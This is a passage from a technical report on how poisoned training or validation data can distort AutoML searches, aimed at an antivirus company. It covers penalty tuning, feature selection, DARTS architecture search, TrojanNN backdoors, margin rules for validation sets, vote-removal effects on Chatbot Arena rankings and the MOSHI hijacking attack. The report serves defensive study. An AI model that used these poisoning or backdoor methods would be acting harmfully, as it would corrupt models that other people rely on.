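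The trusted set doesn't have to be large. When the researchers varied its size, a smaller set gave lower error for digits and clothing, and a larger one gave lower error for aeroplanes and frogs. A smaller set can help because the attacker also used it to design the poison, and poison designed around a few images works less well on new ones. An attacker who can't see the trusted files gains nothing from a larger set, so the result supports keeping the files secret more than it supports collecting fewer.

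A trusted set also can't help with the attack the company fears most, a backdoor set off by the criminal group's trigger. Ordinary trusted files don't contain that trigger, so tuning on them gives no reason to strengthen the penalty. A strong penalty might happen to weaken the backdoor, but the search wouldn't choose it for that reason. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied attacks on overall accuracy and left targeted poisoning for later work.

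### Poisoning the choice of features

Many AutoML tools also select features. The company's files might have a thousand measurable properties, of which a classifier needs perhaps a hundred. L1 regularisation makes this selection during training by setting some features' weights to zero, so that those features have no effect on the result.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested whether an attacker could exploit this by attacking linear classifiers that used L1, L2 or elastic-net regularisation, which combines L1 and L2. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the attacker could completely control which features the classifier selected and so raise its error substantially. All three methods were very vulnerable, though L2 was slightly less so. Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty fixed, so their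 results probably overstate the danger to a defender who re-tunes on clean data.

Bad feature selection can do more damage in AutoML than in a single model. If the software selects features once, before it compares candidate models, every candidate gets the same poor columns, and choosing a different candidate can't recover the missing ones. An attacker might try to remove the column that exposes its malware.

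The company can measure how far a selection has shifted with Kuncheva's consistency index, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used in their own tests. It compares two selections of $k$ features from a total of $d$, where $r$ features appear in both:

$$
I_c = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d - k)}
$$

The index is 1 for identical selections and about 0 for selections that overlap about as much as expected by chance. If the company selects 100 of 1,000 features in each of two runs, it should expect the runs to share 10 features by chance. If they share 70, the index is $(70{,}000 - 10{,}000)/90{,}000$, or about 0.67.

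For each level of poison, the researchers ranked the features by the size of their weights and compared the top ones with those from clean training. The index fell as poison increased on all three image problems, even though the attack was not designed to change the features. Stronger regularisation slowed the fall. Re-tuning the penalty generally gave a result between those for no penalty and a very strong one, because tuning minimises error rather than changes in the list of top features. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy while coming to depend on less relevant features.

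### Random faults in three AutoML tools

Research on the penalty covers one hyperparameter at a time, whereas an AutoML search can change the whole model. Halvari and colleagues tested the whole search in TPOT, H2O and AutoKeras, but with random faults instead of an attacker. They used 1,797 small images of digits and 70,000 larger images of clothing. In some runs they added random noise to the pixels, and in others they rotated each image by a random angle. They gave the tools between 15 minutes and six hours to find a model.

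The table gives the best accuracy on the clothing images with heavy noise or rotation by any angle. Both versions of AutoKeras ran on a graphics processor. The second also trained on randomly cropped, flipped and partly blanked-out copies of the images, a technique called augmentation.

| Tool | Clean training, clean test | Rotated training, clean test | Noisy training, clean test | Noisy training, noisy test |
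|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPOT | 88.2% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 78.2% |
| H2O | 90.5% | 80.5% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| AutoKeras | 92.5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| AutoKeras with augmentation | 94.5% | 88.1% | 74.4% | 85.1% |

The last row shows how much the models' ranking depends on the data used to score them. After training on noisy images, AutoKeras with augmentation came first on noisy test images and last on clean ones. A company that compared these four models on validation data with the same faults as the training data would have picked the one that did worst on clean images.

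The tools also differed in how much their models changed. H2O and AutoKeras mostly kept to the same general kinds of model. TPOT chose a random forest for clean clothing images and for every level of rotation, but as noise increased it moved to boosted trees, then a nearest-neighbour classifier, and finally linear support vector classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat boundary. At the highest noise levels, TPOT did better than AutoKeras.

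A change in the selected model is, on its own, weak evidence of bad data, because some changes had nothing to do with the faults. In four runs on the same clean images with a 90-minute limit, AutoKeras produced a 69-layer network once and a 483-layer network three times. With short time limits, H2O sometimes had time to train only boosted trees.

Halvari and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks from their study, and random faults are not a good substitute for them. The faults affected nearly every training image but left the labels correct, whereas the criminal group controls 1.5% of the company's files and can choose them for effect. Random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of rows, while an attacker can make every row bias the model in the same direction. Training on faulty images often helped when the test images had the same faults. For example, H2O's accuracy on noisy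 clothing images rose from 44.9% to 82.1% when it trained on noisy images. The company therefore can't use the study to estimate how many poisoned files it would take to change which model wins.

### Whether the search can defend itself

More hopefully, TPOT's changes of model suggest that if some models tolerate poison better than others, a search might switch to them automatically. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, for example, random mislabelling hurt the random forest much less than logistic regression, so a search scored on clean data would favour the forest.

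But a model that tolerates one attack may be vulnerable to another. If a search selected a forest because it tolerates random mislabelling, the model would be more exposed to Alparslan's copied-row attack, which succeeded against forests far more often than against logistic regression.

Researchers at Lund University and their colleagues tested the idea on mobile phone networks. Part of a 5G network predicts where phones will move next, and industry standards require operators to retrain these models regularly. An attacker who controls some phones can feed in false movements. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024) gives a sense of the possible harm. In that study, 100 hostile devices in a network of 10,000 subscribers cut prediction accuracy from 75% to 40%, though the attack misled a model already in use and did not poison its training.

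In *AutoML in the Face of Adversity*, Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) found that repeating the AutoML search at each retraining and accepting whichever model won gave worse results than keeping the model from a thorough initial search and retraining only that model on the new data. They varied the share of hostile devices and tried several AutoML tools. They assumed that the attacker did not know when retraining would happen and that the operator could not tell false movements from real ones.

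Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient automatic model selection for mobility prediction*, repeated the comparison with three AutoML tools and data from two simulators, one of them based on a real network. Running the search at every retraining left the system vulnerable to poisoning, and accuracy varied widely. A single well-chosen model from the first search gave steadier results, even when hostile movements made up as much as 10% of the training data. These findings went against the possibility they had started from, that AutoML could make a system more robust by adapting the model to the attacker's patterns.

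This seems to contradict Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who recommend in their 2021 paper that organisations adjust hyperparameters regularly when their data may be untrustworthy. The most likely explanation is that they scored models on different data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned on trusted rows, whereas the phone operator had no way to recognise hostile data, and a search scored on data from the same source can favour models that fit the false movements. The size of the search may also matter, since changing one penalty gives fewer chances to choose badly than choosing among whole model families. Nobody seems to have separated these explanations by running the same full search with and without a trusted set.

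Until someone does, the company should search again only if it can score the candidates on trusted files. Otherwise, it should keep its current model type and settings, which is safe only if the first search was sound. If the criminal group had already submitted its files by then, the company would be keeping a choice that the group had influenced.

### Settings and warning signs

The choices below follow from this evidence. They apply mainly to poisoning that lowers accuracy or changes which candidate is selected. A backdoor could trigger none of the warning signs.

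| Setting | What to choose | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty range | Include values much stronger than clean data would need | The tuned penalty is at the top of the range |
| Data for tuning | A trusted set, not cross-validation on submitted files | Submitted files favour a weaker penalty than trusted files do |
| Feature selection | Repeat it on separate batches of files and compare the lists | The consistency index falls well below its usual value |
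| Time limit | Long enough to train every model family | The winning family changes when the limit changes |
| New searches | Search again only with trusted files for scoring, and enter the old configuration as a candidate | The new winner beats the old configuration on submitted files but not on trusted ones |

The company can find a normal value for each sign by doing several runs on files it has good reason to trust. It should also record the penalty each time it tunes the model. If the penalty used to stay between 1 and 2 on the $\lambda$ scale and then comes out at 5, the training data has changed in a way that makes close fitting harmful. Poison is one possible cause, but a new kind of honest software or a faulty antivirus engine could have the same effect. To narrow down the cause, the company can leave out the newest files, or those from one group of accounts, and tune again. If the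 penalty returns to its usual range, the files it left out are the ones to inspect.

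## Searching for a neural architecture on data that may be poisoned

So far the antivirus company has tuned and compared ready-made types of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. Suppose it also wants a neural network that reads the raw bytes of each file. Neural architecture search (NAS) uses data to choose automatically how many layers the network has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. Poisoned files could therefore affect the network's layout as well as its weights.

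The experiments described here used small images, not malware. They mostly concern cell-based search, in which the software designs one or two small blocks of layers, called cells, and stacks copies of them to build the full network.

### How DARTS designs a network

Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) is the usual example. A DARTS cell consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node holds an intermediate version of the input. Each arrow applies an operation to one node's contents and passes the result to a later node, which adds up everything it receives.

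The operations come from a fixed set. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) uses ten. Six are convolutions, which detect local patterns, and two are pooling operations, which summarise neighbouring values. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged, and "zero" means no connection. Even the slightly smaller set in the original DARTS allows about $10^{18}$ architectures, far too many to train one by one.

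DARTS avoids this by putting every operation on every arrow at once and blending the outputs:

$$
\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)
$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the menu, $x$ is what enters the arrow, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable weight for operation $o$. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns these weights into shares that add up to 1. If an arrow had only three operations, with weights of 1.2 for a skip connection, 0.8 for a convolution and 0.2 for pooling, their shares would be 49%, 33% and 18%.

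The shares change smoothly with $\alpha$, so DARTS can improve the architecture by gradient descent, the same method of many small corrections that trains the network's ordinary weights $\theta$:

$$
\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}\left(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\right)
\quad \text{where} \quad
\theta^*(\alpha) \in \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha)
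$$

This is the two-level problem from the start of the report, with architecture weights in place of a list of algorithms and settings. Solving it exactly would require fully training the network after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead takes one training step, updates $\alpha$ using the validation loss, and repeats.

At the end it keeps only the strongest operation on each arrow and trains the resulting network from scratch. A typical run makes 50 passes over the data for the search and 600 for the final training.

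Poisoned files can shift $\alpha$ through either the training data or the validation data, but they change the finished network only if they change which operation has the largest weight on an arrow. In the three-operation example, the convolution trails the skip connection by 0.4, so poison has to raise the convolution's weight by more than that to replace the skip connection. An increase of 0.3 would leave the finished network unchanged.

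Retraining from scratch also discards the weights from the search, so a backdoor the network learned during the search disappears unless the final training data contain the trigger too or someone has built the backdoor into the architecture.

### Searched networks compared with hand-designed ones

Pang and colleagues attacked seven human-designed networks and the networks produced by ten search methods. One of the search methods, which they call Random, draws architectures at random from the search space. They trained every network with the same settings on three datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet32 (60 classes).

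Before any attack, the searched networks were often more accurate, but not always:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, the best hand-designed network | 96.8% | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 81.7% | 76.6% |
| PC-DARTS, a variant that uses less memory | 96.9% | 77.4% | 74.7% |
| Random | 96.7% | 78.6% | 72.2% |

For the poisoning test, they gave random wrong labels to up to 40% of the training images and measured the drop in clean accuracy. On average, the searched networks lost more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, the difference was about 4 points, and it grew as the poison increased. These are group averages, so they don't show whether every searched network did worse than every hand-designed one. The attack also differs from the one the company fears, because a criminal group with 1.5% of the files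 and no control of the labels couldn't do anything similar.

The backdoor test used TrojanNN, an attack that designs the trigger and alters the network together, aiming the trigger at a few chosen neurons. On CIFAR-10 it worked almost every time against most searched networks and lowered their clean accuracy by less than 3 points. It was less effective against the hand-designed networks, and the difference in success rate was largest when the attack targeted only one neuron. The attacker needs control of the model, so in the company's threat model this would be a dishonest supplier of weights rather than someone who submits files.

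Pang and colleagues also tried three attacks that involve no poisoning and target finished models, which are relevant here because the proposed explanation covers all five attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Makes tiny changes to an image so that the model assigns it a chosen wrong class | On CIFAR-10, over 90% success against searched networks when the target was the second most likely class, and over 75% when it was the least likely |
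| Model stealing | Queries the model and trains a copy on its answers | Copies matched searched networks more closely, with less variation between networks |
| Membership inference | Guesses from the model's answers whether an image was in its training data | On CIFAR-100, hand-designed networks gave away almost nothing; the average score on searched ones was over 0.05 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing |

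The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. Of 1,000 test images, more than 300 led to successful evasion attacks against seven searched networks, but fewer than ten did so against seven hand-designed ones. Seven failures were easier to reach among the searched networks because ten were tested, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The stealing result is not clear-cut. With 8,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a ResNet copy of a DARTS network scored 1.272 and a ResNet copy of another ResNet scored 1.286, where lower means a closer match. DenseNet copies scored 1.115 for the DARTS network and 1.509 for the ResNet. The score is a cross-entropy, which also falls when the original model's answers are more confident, so part of the gap may not reflect how closely the copy matched.

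### Why fast learners might fit poison more easily

Pang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how early the search evaluates its candidates. Fully training each candidate would take too long, so DARTS evaluates an architecture after a single training step, and other methods take similar shortcuts. This favors architectures that learn quickly over ones that learn slowly but end up just as good.

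Networks that learn quickly tend to have two properties. One is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient (the direction and steepness of the loss) changes little when the weights change a little. If $K$ is the smallest number that satisfies the following condition for every pair of weight settings, a smoother loss has a smaller $K$:

$$
\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta') \rVert \le K\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert
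$$

The other property is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient $g$ from a few examples at a time, and the variance measures how far these estimates scatter around their average:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g - \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2\right]
$$

With a smooth loss, each correction remains useful over a longer step. With low variance, the corrections agree with one another. Both help a network fit its training data, including any wrong labels. To connect this with poisoning, Pang and colleagues cite a bound on how far the training loss can remain above its minimum:

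$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\right] \le
\frac{\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t \eta_t^2}{\sum_t \left(2\eta_t - K\eta_t^2\right)}
$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the weights with the lowest loss nearby, $\eta_t$ the size of step $t$, and $\sigma^2$ the largest gradient variance. A smaller $\sigma^2$ reduces the top of the fraction, and a smaller $K$ increases the bottom. With 1,000 steps of size 0.1, a squared starting distance of 10 and $K = 5$, the bound is 6.7 if $\sigma^2$ is 100 and 0.13 if $\sigma^2$ is 1.

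The same properties would help other attackers. Someone who wants to alter an image so that the model misclassifies it also follows a gradient, but with respect to the pixels. A smooth loss makes that gradient a good guide, and low variance makes it easier to estimate for an attacker who can only query the model. A model with a smooth loss is also easier to copy.

The shapes of the cells fit this account. In nine of the searched networks, the cells were wide, and the longest path through a cell averaged just under three connections. All nine contained skip connections, and five had more than one per cell. Earlier work had found that wide, shallow cells train faster. Designers introduced skip connections to let gradients pass through a network easily.

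### Cause or correlation

The gradient measurements support at least part of this explanation. Before training, the gradient variance of the searched networks was more than a hundred times smaller than that of the hand-designed ones. It grew during training, while the variance of the hand-designed networks hardly changed. But variance is an absolute measure, so a network whose gradients are all tiny has a low variance even if its gradient estimates are very noisy relative to their size.

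The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The constant $K$ is hard to measure, so Pang and colleagues plotted the loss around each trained network along two random directions and compared the plots. They show the plots for two searched networks and two hand-designed ones, and report that others looked similar.

The bound only limits how bad the fit can be, so a tighter bound doesn't prove that the fit is better. Bounds of this form also generally require a convex loss, one with a single valley, which neural networks don't have.

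Random is the most useful comparison because its architectures come from the same search space but are chosen without any preference for fast learning. Most searched networks behaved alike under the backdoor and membership attacks, but Random behaved differently. This suggests that the selection matters, and not only the search space. It doesn't show that fast learning is responsible, because a search changes many properties of an architecture at once.

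A better test is to change the suspected features and see whether the vulnerability changes. Pang and colleagues made three variants of DARTS. One has a deeper cell, whose longest path has five connections. Another replaces the skip connections with convolutions, and the last does both. The researchers then repeated three of the attacks on these variants, using CIFAR-10.

| Version | Evasion, second most likely class | Evasion, least likely class | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership score |
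|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

Both changes made these attacks less successful, as the explanation predicts. The deeper cell also made the network harder to steal.

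Under random label poisoning, by contrast, both changes made the accuracy loss worse, especially the deeper cell. This is the opposite of what we would expect if searched networks suffer from wrong labels because they learn too easily. Pang and colleagues reply that a deeper network also has more trouble fitting the clean data, and that this lowers accuracy more than resisting the wrong labels raises it. That may be right, but if ease of fitting can either increase or reduce the loss, it no longer predicts which architecture will lose more accuracy.

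So the explanation has reasonable support for evasion, some for backdoors, and weak support for label poisoning. A more direct experiment would run the same search twice on the same data, judging candidates early in one run and after full training in the other, and then poison both winners. This would take a lot of compute, because searches judge candidates early to avoid training them fully.

### Poisoning the search itself

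Pang and colleagues applied their poison after the architecture was fixed. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether poison can make the search choose a worse architecture. They tested four search algorithms against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and saw only small drops in accuracy even with a lot of poison.

A small drop can still matter if searching brings only a small gain. The first version of the study, from 2024, shows this clearly because it gives results for DARTS on CIFAR-10 alone. The researchers poisoned the data before the search, then trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean data, so any drop had to come from the architecture. They averaged the results over five runs.

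With clean data, the networks that DARTS chose reached 97.20% accuracy and randomly drawn architectures reached 96.88%, so the search gained only 0.32 points. That would be about six of the company's 2,000 validation files. When the researchers reversed the search to find a bad architecture, the result still reached 93.46% after clean training. This search space contains few really bad choices, which limits what any attack on the search can achieve.

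Their own attack altered images slightly and left the labels correct. They borrowed the method from Witches' Brew, an existing technique for poisoning a model's weights, and adjusted the images to steer DARTS towards the bad architecture. They designed one version of the poison against a single supernet, the large network that holds all the blended operations, and the other against six supernets at different stages of training. For comparison, they added random noise to some images or gave them random wrong labels.

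| Attack on the search data | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed changes, one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Designed changes, six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The designed changes did no more damage than noise. Wrong labels did more, lowering accuracy by a full point when 5% of labels were wrong. That was about three times what the search had gained, so the company would have done better to pick an architecture at random. Doubling the share of wrong labels to 10% didn't lower accuracy further, and accuracy varied by almost half a point between runs at both levels. Five runs are enough to show that wrong labels hurt the search, but not to say exactly how much.

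The worst architecture from the wrong-label runs had one convolution and otherwise only skip connections, which pass their input along unchanged. The researchers suggest that when labels contradict the images, extracting more detail from the images mostly adds error, so skip connections look better.

They offer two reasons for the failure of the designed attack. First, changes that work against one set of network weights may not work against another, and DARTS produces different weights on every run. Second, even with 10% of the data poisoned, the clean images still steer the search toward useful operations. A cleverer attack might overcome both problems, so this failure doesn't prove that DARTS resists every attack of its kind.

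The 2025 version adds a comparison of search types. Coalson and colleagues found that algorithms that train networks during the search were the least robust, because they rely most on the data. Training-free methods, which score an architecture without training it, were the most robust. But the architectures they chose performed about as well as random ones, so poisoning could do little to lower their performance.

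### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study says that searched networks are more vulnerable to poisoning, and the other says that poisoning barely affects the search. They poisoned different stages, so both can be right. Let $a(s, t)$ be the accuracy on clean test data when the search uses data $s$ and the final training uses data $t$, with $c$ for clean data and $p$ for poisoned data. If the same poisoned files go into both stages, the total loss is

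$$
a(c,c) - a(p,p) = \left[a(c,c) - a(p,c)\right] + \left[a(p,c) - a(p,p)\right]
$$

Coalson and colleagues measured the first bracket, the harm from a worse layout. The second bracket is the harm from training that layout on poisoned data. Pang and colleagues measured a similar quantity, $a(c,c) - a(c,p)$, which is the harm from poisoned training when the layout was chosen beforehand.

The effects measured in these studies can't simply be added together, because a search on poisoned data might choose an architecture that is better or worse at resisting the same poison. An architecture made mostly of skip connections, for example, has less capacity to memorise wrong labels but also less to learn the right ones. Neither study measured $a(p,p)$, the result a company would get if it used the same submitted files throughout.

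The company could measure it in a rehearsal with files it has good reason to trust:

| Search data | Final training data | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal accuracy |
| Poisoned | Clean | Harm from a worse layout |
| Clean | Poisoned | Harm to the weights of a good layout |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Total harm |

As in any rehearsal, it should repeat each combination several times and measure the attack success rate as well as accuracy.

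If the company can properly check only part of its data, it should start with the final training files, because they determine the model's weights, including any backdoor learned from data. Poison in the search can change only the architecture, and on CIFAR-10 even a deliberately bad architecture lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### What the remedies cost

An easy option is to run the search on different data from the final training. Coalson and colleagues found that a search could still produce better architectures when it ran on a different kind of data, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. The architecture apparently doesn't depend much on the exact images, which also helps explain why poisoning a few of them changes so little. The company could search on an older archive that outsiders can no longer add to, then train the chosen architecture on current files. It would have to check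 that this works for malware, because digits and photographs may have more in common than old and new malicious programs do.

It could also use submitted files for the training steps and tune the architecture weights $\alpha$ on its trusted set, as it would tune a regularisation penalty. Neither study tried this, and a small trusted set might not be enough to tune so many architecture weights.

Training-free search gives the data less influence, but it may give up most of the benefit of searching. How much that matters depends on the dataset. In results from Pang and colleagues, DARTS beat Random by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on ImageNet32, although PC-DARTS did 1.2 points worse than Random on CIFAR-100. A search can therefore gain more on harder problems, but an attacker can also do more damage by undoing that gain.

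Training-free search looks better on HyperAI's *Neural Architecture Search On Nas Bench 201 1*, a leaderboard for a common search benchmark. It lists a test accuracy of 92.63% for EPE-NAS, which estimates performance without training, 94.36% for β-DARTS, which adds regularisation to DARTS, and only 54.30% for one version of plain DARTS. The leaderboard gathers results from separate papers, so small differences mean little, but 54.30% is too low to attribute to differences in procedure. No attacker was involved, so a terrible architecture isn't proof of poisoning, and neither is a cell full of skip connections. Earlier research cited by Pang and colleagues found that the skip connection often ends up with the largest weight in an ordinary, well-run search.

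The software can reduce the number of skip connections by multiplying the skip connection's weight by a number between 0 and 1 at each step. In the three-operation example, a factor of 0.5 lowers that weight from 1.2 to 0.6. The shares become 35% for the skip connection, 42% for the convolution and 23% for pooling, so the search selects the convolution.

Deeper cells take more work, either to rewire a finished cell by hand or to train longer before judging each architecture. Pang and colleagues suggest taking five training steps instead of one before each correction to $\alpha$, which lengthens the search. With both changes, the backdoor still worked in 84.2% of attempts and clean accuracy dropped by more than before. Both changes also worsened the damage from wrong labels, so they are a poor choice for a company that mainly fears mislabelled files.

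Another option is to leave the search unchanged and strengthen the resulting network with adversarial training, which repeatedly creates altered inputs that fool the current network and teaches it to classify them correctly. When Pang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the network found by DARTS became about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones, while those found by other methods, such as DrNAS, remained less accurate and less robust. Adversarial training defends against altered inputs after deployment, so this result does not show whether it helps against poisoned training data.

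Finally, the search could include robustness in its objective. For evasion, this means adding the loss on altered inputs to the ordinary validation loss:

$$
\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}\left(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\right) + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\left(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\right)
$$

The number $\mu$ sets how much ordinary performance the company will give up for robustness. Poisoning is harder to include, because its effect appears only after training. The software would have to train a second set of weights on data containing simulated poison, roughly doubling the computation in the training steps. The result would also be tuned to the simulated attack and could be more vulnerable to others. In the DARTS variants, the changes that made backdoors less successful increased the harm from wrong labels. Pang and colleagues leave open whether accuracy, robustness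 and a fast search fundamentally conflict.

Before doing any of this, the company should check that searching helps at all. It can train a hand-designed network and a few random architectures on the same files as the searched one, then score all of them on trusted files. Two thousand files would be too few to reliably measure a lead as small as the 0.32 points on CIFAR-10. If the searched network's lead is that small, the hand-designed network is the safer choice, because no submitted file influenced its layout.

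## Protecting the validation data that picks the winner

When the top candidate models have close scores, a handful of the antivirus company's 2,000 validation files can decide which one is selected, even if the training data is clean.

### How many files it takes

Suppose candidate A classifies 1,820 of the validation files correctly and candidate B classifies 1,808 correctly. A leads by 12 files, or 0.6 percentage points. Each file that only A gets right adds one to this lead, and each file that only B gets right subtracts one. Files that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it.

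An attacker does the most damage by replacing a file that only A gets right with one that only B gets right. Each replacement shifts the gap by two correct answers, so six replacements tie the candidates and seven, or 0.35% of the validation set, put B ahead.

Replacing chosen files requires write access to the validation set. The criminal group in the company's threat model can only add files, and each added file moves the gap by 1, so the group needs 13. It can expect about 30 of its 300 submissions to end up in the validation set. Finding programs that A misclassifies but B doesn't is harder, because the group doesn't know which candidates will lead. It could train several likely models on public malware data and submit the programs on which they disagree.

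The same counting gives a rule for when a choice is safe. For validation file $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only A is right, $-1$ if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The gap $G$ is the sum of these values. Replacing one file changes one $d_i$ by at most 2, so after $k$ replacements the new gap $G'$ satisfies

$$
G' \ge G - 2k
$$

A stays ahead whenever $G > 2k$, so with a gap of 12, it stays ahead after any five replacements. The company only has to check A's gap over the runner-up, because A leads every other candidate by at least as much.

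The company sees the scores only after any attack, but it can apply the rule in reverse. If an attacker supplied at most $k$ of the validation files and A leads by more than $2k$ files, A would also have led with honest files in their place. The company plans for 40 hostile validation files, so a lead of 12 files gives it no assurance, and it needs a lead of at least 81 files, or 4.05 points.

Even then, the harm is limited. If B wins after $k$ replacements, it trailed A by at most $2k$ on the honest files. Selection regret, measured on those files, is therefore at most $2k/n$ for a validation set of $n$ files. That is 4 percentage points for 40 replacements and 0.7 for seven.

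### When the rule doesn't apply

The rule assumes that the candidates stay fixed while the validation files change, but in many searches the candidates change too. Bayesian optimisation uses early scores to propose later candidates, and some training procedures stop when the validation score stops improving. *GeNeX* (2026), which presents a method for building ensembles without overfitting to the validation set, counts how often a search uses that set. If the software trains $N$ models and keeps the best of $q$ saved versions of each, it has made $N \times q$ queries before it starts to build an ensemble. An attacker could influence the small selection made at each query.

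The rule also assumes clean training data. If the group's files are in the training set too, they can change how a candidate classifies honest validation files, so the number of replaced rows no longer bounds the damage. Certificates, which prove that a result can't change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of rows, exist for training data but are harder to obtain.

Cross-validation breaks the rule for a similar reason. Each validation file also helps train most of the models, so one replaced file can change the predictions on thousands of others.

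Searches that eliminate candidates in rounds need a safe margin in every round. To be sure that the same 32 of 64 candidates survive the first round of successive halving, the company needs a gap of more than $2k$ files between the candidates in 32nd and 33rd place, which will often be only a file or two apart. An attacker could keep in a candidate that starts poorly but goes on to win, or eliminate the one that would have won before it finishes training.

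The company can still meet all these conditions at the end of a search by training a shortlist of models on data it trusts, freezing them, and scoring each one once on files the search never used. The margin rule then covers the choice among those models, but not how they made the shortlist.

### One confident mistake under log loss

Many searches rank candidates by log loss, where lower is better, instead of accuracy. The log loss for each file is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the candidate assigned to the correct label. A candidate that assigns the correct label 99% adds 0.01 to its total, and one that assigns it 50% adds 0.69. Log loss favors candidates with realistic confidence, but it has no upper limit.

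Suppose A's average log loss is lower than B's by 0.002 over 2,000 files, which is a total of 4 units. The attacker adds one file, to whose correct label A gives a probability of 0.000001 and B gives 0.01. Both are badly wrong, but A pays far more for it:

$$
-\ln(0.000001) + \ln(0.01) = 13.82 - 4.61 = 9.21
$$

A's lead of 4 becomes a deficit of 5.21, so B wins. If the candidates had been compared on accuracy, the same file would not have changed the result, because both misclassified it.

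The label on this file can be correct. The file could be malware that antivirus engines recognise but A scores as almost certainly harmless. Some penalty for that error is reasonable, but here the penalty from one file outweighs A's advantage on all the others. The group therefore doesn't need to control the labels, and a check for wrong labels won't flag the file.

### A leader that depended on two votes

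A large dataset doesn't make a thin margin safe. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, examined rankings of language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores $\theta$ with the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ at

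$$
P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}
$$

The researchers looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every set, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

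Some arenas also publish rankings based on bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the votes. Huang and colleagues found cases where the clear leader in such a ranking no longer led alone after they removed a few votes. The bootstrap measures how much a ranking varies by chance, so it doesn't account for an attacker who chooses the votes that matter most.

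MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Better questions and judges may explain this, but wider gaps between the models' scores may too, since rankings were generally easier to change when scores were close.

Huang and colleagues only removed existing votes, so none of this involved an attack. They cite work by Min and colleagues in which injecting a few hundred votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

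The company can run an even simpler version of this check, with no approximation, because its finalists are fixed. It can sort the validation files by how much each favours the leader, remove them one at a time from the most favourable down until the leader changes, and then inspect the files it removed.

### An attack that chooses the winner

MOSHI (model selection hijacking) is an attack that alters only the validation set. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues describe it in the preprint *Moshi Moshi?* (2025), and a shorter version appeared at the ESANN conference in April 2026. The attacker picks a property, called the hijack metric, and tries to make the search select a candidate with a high value of it. *Moshi Moshi?* tests four hijack metrics: error on clean data, prediction time, energy use and the number of active neurons, which tends to rise with energy use.

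They suggest two situations in which an attacker might control the validation data but not the training data. Websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle host datasets already split into training, validation and test sets, so one altered validation file could affect many projects. A dishonest cloud provider could also supply a validation set that steers its customers towards models that cost more to run.

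MOSHI creates its validation rows with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses each example into a short list of numbers while the other rebuilds the example from that list. Training also pushes the lists towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so feeding random numbers from that distribution into the second network produces new examples. MOSHI adds a hijack term $H$ to the usual training loss:

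$$
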